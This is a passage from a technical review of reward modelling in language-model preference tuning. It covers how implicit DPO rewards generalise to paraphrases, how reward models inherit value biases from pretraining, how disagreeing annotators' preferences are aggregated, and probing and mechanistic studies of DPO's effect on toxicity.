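Their own explanation starts with a single training step. Suppose that the step uses a pair in which y_w was preferred to y_l, and that we then score a different answer, y′, to a prompt x′. To isolate the effect of the readout, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. The score of the explicit model changes by

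Δr(x′, y′) = c · h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) )

Here c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate and with how badly the model currently ranks the pair. The new answer's reward rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. Its exact words affect the reward only through this representation. Networks tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so what the model learns from one wording can carry over to another.

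For the implicit model, the change is approximately

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ c · β² · ( S(y_w) − S(y_l) )

S(y) = Σ ρ(k, l) · h(x′, y′_<k) · h(x, y_<l), summed over all positions k in y′ and l in y

The representations are still there, but each term has a weight that depends on the tokens at the two positions:

ρ(k, l) = m − p − q + o

- m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ.
- p is the probability of the new answer's token at the position in the training answer.
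- q is the probability of the training answer's token at the position in the new answer.
- o is the chance that two tokens drawn independently, one from each position's distribution, would match.

ρ is positive when the tokens match, and the implicit model then behaves much like the explicit one. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be when either token could easily have replaced the other, as with synonyms. A step that raises the score of a preferred answer can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

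An invented example with single-token answers shows the difference. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" probabilities of 30% each, and "no" and "never" 20% each. The explicit model represents "yes" as (1, 0.5), "sure" as (1, −0.5), "no" as (−1, 0.5) and "never" as (−1, −0.5), where the first number encodes agreement and the second wording. Training takes one step on a preference for "yes" over "no", with c and β set to 1 and a prompt representation of length 1.

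| Answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | +2 | +0.9 |
| "sure" | +2 | −0.1 |
| "no" | −2 | −1.1 |
| "never" | −2 | −0.1 |

After this step, the explicit model scores both forms of agreement above both forms of disagreement, but the implicit model gives "sure" and "never" the same score. The step raised the logit of "yes" by 1, lowered that of "no" by 1 and left the other two unchanged. Normalising the probabilities then lowers the log-probability of every answer by the same amount, so the differences between the answers stay the same. That amount is 0.1 in the formula's approximation, which is meant for smaller steps than this one, and the exact figure is 0.33.

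Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for single-token answers and fixed representations. However long training lasts, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared as answers in the training data, even after it ranks every training pair correctly. One direction in representation space separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin, and the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the representations distinguish good answers from bad ones.

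The implicit model's failure concerns new answers. Under similar conditions, implicit rewards can still generalise well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same, as Im and Li proved in 2025.

### The paraphrase experiment

To test the mechanism in full networks, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained all the weights on 80 prompts, then tested the reward models on the original answers and on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The table shows averages over four small language models, with three training runs each.

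| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models' accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so they had learned something that put the paraphrases in the wrong order, rather than just failing to learn about the new words. A likely cause is the opening word "My". Half of the rejected training answers began with it and none of the preferred ones did, but both paraphrases of the preferred answers began with it. Training that makes "My" less probable as an opening would lower the scores of the paraphrases that should have ranked higher.

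If so, the experiment clearly shows that implicit rewards can depend on superficial features of the wording, but the 2% accuracy is partly due to the choice of a few handwritten sentences. Other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy near 50%, as in the theorem, or above it. The explicit models were trained on the same sentences, including the misleading "My", but ranked every paraphrase correctly.

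### Tests on chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 general chat comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and another on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. On average, both implicit and explicit reward models ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracies over the six models.

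| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on mathematics | Implicit, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
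| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The most striking result is for models trained on RewardMATH. Explicit and implicit models were equally accurate on new RewardMATH problems. But on the mathematics problems in RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the text was different, and the explicit models were almost perfect while the implicit ones were close to guessing.

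The chat results fit the theory less well. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, and they are less accurate on every reworded version. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount for both, 6.5 percentage points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. With translation into French, the explicit models fell by 10.7 points and the implicit models by only 3.0. Most of the gap in accuracy between them was already present on the ordinary test set.

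Razin and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that ordinary test answers already resemble paraphrases, because they have the same kind of content as the training answers in different words. This is plausible, since both kinds of model fitted the training pairs almost perfectly and differed in accuracy only on new ones. The implicit models also had less accuracy to lose, because guessing scores 50%. Even so, the chat tests alone wouldn't show that wording is the cause.

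When models were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, the implicit ones often did better. They scored higher on code after both kinds of training, by 8 and 14 points, and chat-trained implicit models scored 22 points higher than explicit ones on RewardBench mathematics. Explicit rewards therefore don't generalise better everywhere. The theory doesn't predict an advantage of this size for implicit models, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause for future work. A developer who plans to use a chat-trained reward model on code has some reason to try the implicit version.

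They also tested two other possible causes with Llama 3.1 8B. The first was that an implicit reward depends on the representation at every position, including early ones that can't reflect the full meaning of the answer. But an explicit model that averaged the representations of all positions showed the same pattern as the usual explicit model. The second was the reference model in the implicit reward, but removing it didn't close the gap either. The general pattern also held with different learning rates and values of β.

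Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it stays the same if the Bradley–Terry probability of the right choice falls from 95% to 55%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing whether that probability falls systematically under ten kinds of change, including noisy prompts and answers in a different style. The size of the score gaps also matters for training. Earlier theoretical work by Razin and others found that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores. On the UltraFeedback test set, the scores of the two answers in a pair were 1.01 standard deviations apart under the explicit models and 0.81 under the implicit ones.

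### Does the tuned model rank answers correctly itself?

The tests so far scored answers by their log-ratios, not their probabilities under π. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often π gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the tuned models it tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

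On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which records the votes of several raters, four such models scored only 40% to 42%. This is partly because people often prefer longer answers, which tend to be less probable. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, as SimPO does, raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

Some errors would remain even after perfect training. If a fraction α of people prefer y_w, the ideal policy satisfies

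π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = ( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) · ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β)

With α = 73% and β = 1, the last factor is 2.7, too small to rank C above B in the three-answer example. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 21,000, so a weaker penalty causes far fewer such errors. By the paper's calculation, perfect training would rank about 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly for three of the four models, at the median of the β values considered. The reference model's influence on the ideal policy therefore explains little of the shortfall.

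Much of the shortfall arises because DPO training corrects few of the reference model's wrong rankings. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened gaps between answers it already ranked correctly. By the point of lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

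The DPO loss makes it hard to correct pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is d higher than the preferred answer's. The tuned model gives the preferred answer the higher probability only if the loss for that pair is at most −log σ(βd). With β = 0.1 and d = 50, which is possible for long answers, the loss has to fall to 0.007, which means predicting a 99.3% chance that people choose the preferred answer. If they actually choose it 73% of the time, a well-fitted model should predict about 73%, which is too low to correct the ranking.

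A low ranking accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the preferences, because its log-ratios may rank answers correctly even when its probabilities don't. But the log-ratios can still be wrong on new answers. In later experiments by Razin and colleagues, implicit rewards trained on chat data ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly but only 65% of new ones.

Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better text. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The paper suggests that widening the gaps between preferred and rejected answers too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

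### Information that the probabilities leave out

In the paraphrase experiment, Razin and colleagues also examined the four language models before any reward training. They computed the direction in the hidden representations that best separated the preferred from the rejected original answers. This direction correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the models that had only been pretrained. The representations already encoded the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, so an explicit readout only had to use it. The implicit models started from the same networks but got 98% of the paraphrased pairs wrong.

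Using a probability as the reward doesn't in itself cause the problem. Razin and colleagues also trained models to read an answer, followed by a question about whether it was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These models ranked the paraphrased agreement answers perfectly. On UltraFeedback they scored 71.4%, and 66.7% after paraphrasing, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. The probability of "Yes" depends on the representation of the whole answer, whereas the implicit reward adds up the probabilities of the answer's own words. "Sure" may have a low implicit reward only because the training data used "yes", even though the network may still represent "sure" as agreement.

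Finding a direction in a network's hidden states that separates good answers from bad ones still requires labelled comparisons. Finding one also doesn't show that the network uses it when generating text. Researchers can study that with probes of the hidden states and experiments that alter them.

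## Do a reward model's values come from the annotators or from pretraining?

An explicit reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and training on comparisons only adjusts representations that the network already has. Two reward models built on different language models may therefore generalise differently from the same comparisons.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

An earlier study scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variants of "Love" scored highest in one Gemma-based model and variants of "Freedom" in a Llama-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the earlier study, looked for a pattern in these differences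 by comparing ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

The new study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computing time, the researchers scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One lists words for *agency*, the pursuit of one's own goals ("freedom", "success"), and *communion*, relationships with others ("love", "family"). The other covers five moral themes.

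When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which the researchers call a medium effect. Both families favoured communion words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based ones.

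The results for the moral themes are harder to interpret. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as we would expect from a real difference in values. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher for both, which could just mean that they score those words highly whatever the question.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

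If the reward models inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the agency and communion nouns. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also compared the models over their whole shared vocabulary, using the fact that the log-ratio between any two models defines a relative reward. Because raw log-ratios are unreliable for junk tokens that neither model would say, they multiplied each one by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*:

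½ · ( π₁(y | x) + π₂(y | x) ) · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) )

Suppose a junk token has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the first model and 10⁻⁶ under the second, and "Freedom" has probabilities of 10% and 50%. The raw log-ratios are 13.8 and 1.6, so the junk token looks far more important. After weighting, the junk token scores 0.000007 and "Freedom" scores 0.48.

The weighted score is no longer a reward in the sense of the RLHF formula. In the three-answer example, A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but weighted scores of −0.34, 0.08 and 0.27, so the equal gaps become unequal. The score always has the same sign as the log-ratio, but its size also depends on how often the models give the answer. It is better for finding the most visible differences between two models than for measuring how much either one "values" a word.

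To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty", then compared it with the original on nine held-out prompts. All ten words ranked in the top ten by weighted score. Weighting by the fine-tuned model's probability alone worked equally well, but the researchers preferred the average because swapping the two models then reverses the ranking. This was an easy test, since the fine-tuned model gave almost no other answers, but several other measures failed it.

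The score ranked "Freedom" first among the tokens that distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. "Love" ranked second for Gemma, behind a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, all instruction-tuned and ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. These results are not independent, because the pairings reuse the same ten models and a single prompt. The gap between the two words tended to grow with model size. This could mean that larger models differ more in their values, but the score would also grow if larger models concentrated more probability on their most likely answer.

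### Training on identical comparisons

The ten reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. When trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the two models differed most at the start in how they ranked agency and communion words. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one for communion words such as "families".

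The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. Changing the dataset made little difference, but using more data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 106,000 comparisons did not bring them into line with the others. A large gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method preserves the network's ability to generate text and may also preserve its original biases.

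Because the data were identical, the annotators can't have caused the differences between the trained models. But this doesn't show how much of what the models have in common came from the annotators. Few preference datasets are likely to contain one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the annotators' votes may have had little direct effect on these scores. The differences between models could be smaller for the kinds of response that annotators compared. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but nobody has shown that the difference between Gemma and Llama carries over to full-length replies. The experiments also covered only open models, and the controlled training used only small ones.

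"Pretraining" is also too simple a name for the source, since the controlled experiments started from instruction-tuned models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much later training stages change the positions chat models express. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training models to imitate written answers changed these positions quickly. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on conversations from the WildChat dataset raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, while training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

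Tuning on a standard preference dataset afterwards usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. With DPO, no stance on the three reported topics moved by more than 13 points. SimPO fit this pattern less well, raising support on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons whose two answers clearly differed in values, preference tuning could reshape the model's positions. Annotators can therefore change a model's values, but only if the answers they compare express different values.

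### A preference for familiar text

Annotators may also reinforce what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and call this *typicality bias*. Using the reference model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

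where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. As with the endogenous reward, the log π_ref term raises the power of π_ref in the ideal policy:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, so tuning makes the responses that π_ref already favoured more dominant. A weaker KL penalty increases the effect. In the three-answer example with β = 1, setting α to 0.57 changes the ideal probabilities of A, B and C from 28%, 38% and 34% to 42%, 39% and 19%. If all three answers were equally useful, A would rise from 60% to 72%, and to 99% at β = 0.1. An unbiased reward would have left it at 60% in both cases.

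The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. (GPT-4 had labelled one of the four, so that part of the evidence doesn't concern human taste.)

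These results show that preferred text tends to be more probable, but correctness is only one part of usefulness. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. The two are the same for a single-token answer. For a 200-token response, 0.57 times the average is 0.00285 times the total, so at β = 0.05 the exponent is 1.06, which is a mild sharpening and far from a collapse onto one answer. For a ten-token answer at the same β, the exponent would be 2.1.

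Measurements at each stage of tuning also suggest that preference data are not the main reason tuned models write more predictably. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) collected short stories from two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, before and after each stage. They measured predictability as the average surprise per token (the negative log-probability) under a base model from the other family. Surprise fell by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr after training on written examples. DPO then reduced these drops slightly, to 7% and 24%. They also asked the models which of two stories was better. By their best estimates, tuning raised the preference for the more predictable story by less than 1 percentage point, although the increase could have been about 5 points on the most different pairs. The study used only ten writing prompts and models of 7 billion parameters, so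 it doesn't rule out typicality bias, but it suggests that training on written examples is the larger cause.

The tuned model can still produce less typical answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of just one response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

### One reward for people who disagree

Annotators often disagree, and not only because of the random noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when their opinions differ, a reward fitted to unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating a randomly chosen alternative. IPO is based on the same kind of reward.

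Their example has three options, here called X, Y and Z, and three groups of people who value them differently. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry rewards that fit the resulting votes, with Z set to 0.

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | to 30% | to 10% | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
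| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

X has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. Y still gets the highest reward, because 90% of people prefer it to Z. The fitted model predicts that 54% of people prefer Y to X, when only 40% do. The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike. This can be a sensible compromise, but it can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the students who need them.

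If people's values differ from the average by random amounts that follow the same distribution for every response, the Borda count and the average value give the same ranking. But in general, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone. For example, if half of the people gain 3 from a response relative to an alternative and half lose 1, the votes split 50–50 and the average is +1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the votes still split 50–50, but the average is −1.

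The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If slightly more than a sixth of X's supporters falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, X would get the highest reward.

Disagreement can also come from the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of comparisons, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range, which penalises those that people disagree about. This lowered the figure to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

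### Votes, paraphrases and cycles

A Borda count depends on which alternatives are compared. If annotators compared only X and Y, X would get the higher reward, but adding Z puts Y ahead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this is a particular problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase counts as another candidate, so the rewards can depend on how often the model that wrote the candidates repeated itself. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but this requires a definition of "close".

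Halpern and colleagues note that the ideal policy's log-ratios rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The implicit reward of a perfectly tuned model may therefore describe a compromise that no individual annotator holds. If developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, the resulting rule instead ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, that rule puts X first.

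Ge and colleagues studied reward models that keep the network's representations fixed and learn only the final readout. They proved that such a model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, because one set of weights must also fit all the other comparisons. In these models, the representations inherited from the language model limit which of the annotators' preferences the reward can express. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent such reversals.

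If each person makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. The developer can then choose openly between, for example, maximizing average value and following a rule that protects minorities.

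*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, instead of fitting a single reward. The difference matters most when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If all three majorities are the same size, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. If the reference model does the same, all three log-ratios are 0, as they would be if nobody had any preference among the answers.

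## Is there a representation of wanted behaviour inside the network?

A tuned model's probabilities show the effects of its training, but not whether the network contains anything like a score for good behaviour. Researchers look for such a score in the network's hidden states, and their findings can support three claims of different strength. A quantity is *decodable* if someone can predict it from the hidden states. The network *uses* the quantity if changing the quantity's representation changes the output in the expected way. The network *aims at* the quantity if it picks outputs because they would raise the quantity.

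A car that displays the outside temperature has an internal reading that an observer can decode. If the car also warns of ice below 3°C, it uses the reading, but nothing in it acts to warm the air. A thermostat does act to change the temperature of a room, but it responds to its sensor, so holding a candle to the sensor makes it turn off the heating while the room is still cold. To test whether a network aims at something, a researcher would similarly look for cases where its internal reading differs from the outside world, and check which of the two its behaviour follows.

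Researchers show that a quantity is decodable by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts the quantity from hidden states. A successful probe is weak evidence that the network represents the quantity, because hidden states contain thousands of numbers and the probe can rely on any of them. If the harmful prompts in a dataset happen to be longer, a probe for harmfulness may only be measuring length.

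Showing that a network uses a representation requires an intervention on its hidden states. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two tests for a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding the direction, which researchers call *steering*, should induce the behaviour, and removing the hidden state's component along the direction should suppress it. For a hidden state of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), adding two units of the direction gives (4.2, 2.6). The component along the direction is 2.6, and removing it from the original hidden state gives (1.44, −1.08).

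### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used *temporal-difference learning*, which trains the prediction at each token to match the prediction at the next one, and the last prediction to match the result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). They tested the probes on the question alone, before the model had written anything.

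The probe's accuracy hardly fell when the coordinates of the hidden state with the smallest weights in the probe were removed, even when fewer than 1% of the coordinates were kept. The remaining coordinates are called *value neurons*, by analogy with brain cells that represent how valuable an option is. Similar sets appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and the sets for different datasets overlapped much more than chance would predict.

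Before an answer began, the predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a question the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At this stage, the probe may therefore be partly decoding visible signs that a question is difficult. At the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

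To test whether the model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had scored 75.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards, with the same share of coordinates zeroed in each row.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
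|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Best for predicting the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

The network needs these coordinates to do mathematics, but that doesn't show it uses them to predict success. A model that lost only its prediction of success might stop too early or miss its own mistakes, whereas an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates with unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt any computation. They also say that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and they call the experiments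 preliminary. A better test would raise the predicted value without changing anything else, then check whether the model became more confident or stopped looking for errors.

The researchers checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science questions in ARC. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. However, the intervention harmed mathematics least in layer 2, and a long solution gives a damaged network more chances to fail. If the damage caused a fatal error at 0.14% of tokens, about half of 500-token solutions would fail, but fewer than 1% of five-token answers would.

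A second group, the *dopamine neurons*, predicts changes in the chance of success. If a model would solve a problem 40% of the time from one point and 80% after the next paragraph, that paragraph has a temporal-difference error of +0.4. Xu and colleagues estimated these errors by having the model finish the solution many times from each paragraph break. They then trained probes on the paragraphs where the chance changed by more than 0.3. Zeroing value neurons in early layers destroyed the ability of dopamine neurons in later layers to predict the errors, while zeroing random neurons had little effect.

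They also used the dopamine probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step of a solution. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Choosing by implicit reward, with the base model as the reference, gave 63.5%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on the outcomes of thousands of mathematical continuations. But the result still shows that hidden states can contain information about individual steps that is hard to get from the log-ratios.

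The "value" in these experiments is expected success, an ordinary average over the model's own continuations, unlike the soft value in the theory of logits. Developers had trained the Qwen models in the main experiments with rewards for correct answers, so for these models expected success is also the expected training reward. For a chat model the two can differ widely. It may refuse to give instructions for picking a lock even though they would very likely be accurate, so a high prediction of success doesn't mean that the model treats the answer as wanted.

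### What preference tuning changes

If training gives a network an internal score for approved behaviour, comparing the network before and after tuning might reveal it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 that they tuned with DPO to write less toxic text.

Much of what a layer adds to the hidden state comes from units called *MLP neurons*. Each one multiplies the hidden state by a fixed list of numbers, its key vector, to get an activation. It then scales a second fixed list, its output direction, by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state. (Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the hidden state.) Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for MLP neurons whose output directions were similar to the probe's.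 Several of them raised the probability of insults or swear words. Subtracting one such neuron's output direction from the last hidden state lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, so the network uses these directions.

DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons were intact but less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the hidden state away from the region that triggers them. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the score returned to 0.458, which shows that the tuned model had kept its capacity for toxic text.

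Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They used *activation patching*, setting selected neurons in the untuned model to their average activations after DPO. If lower activation of toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, patching those neurons should have reproduced most of it. The table shows average toxicity scores from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used.

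| Model | Untuned | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. A little over half of them wrote less in the toxic direction than before, and the rest wrote more. The table divides all the neurons that wrote less into "four groups", according to whether they point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are positive or slightly negative. DPO tends to lower the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raise those of neurons that point away.

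Patching the four groups beat DPO in two models and did slightly worse in the other two. Patching had an advantage, because the selection leaves out every neuron that DPO pushed the wrong way. The four groups also contain about half of all MLP neurons, so the result describes a diffuse change more than it identifies a mechanism. But it does rule out the simpler explanation that DPO switches off a few bad neurons. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the weights hardly change, and they agree that tuning hides harmful capabilities without removing them.

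Many small changes can add up to a simple overall change. *MetaSteer* (2026), which builds on work by Raina and colleagues, approximates DPO's effect as adding one fixed direction to the final hidden state. For a single pair of tokens, this is the shift in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". Extending it to a whole dataset requires assuming that the changes are small. Lee and colleagues observed such a shift in GPT-2, where DPO moved the hidden states by a similar amount in a similar direction for different prompts.

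Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. This lowered toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more in the other three models, though the text was somewhat less accurate. The method needs only a direction that represents toxicity. A direction computed from the embeddings (input vectors) of five rude words and five friendly ones gave comparable results. Neither direction contains information about which responses people preferred.

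These studies support the claim that networks represent toxicity and use that representation when generating text. They don't show that the tuned network also stores a separate reward and uses it. DPO can make toxic text less likely by shifting hidden states, in which case researchers calculate the implicit reward from the outputs of the tuned and reference models.

### The first tokens of an answer

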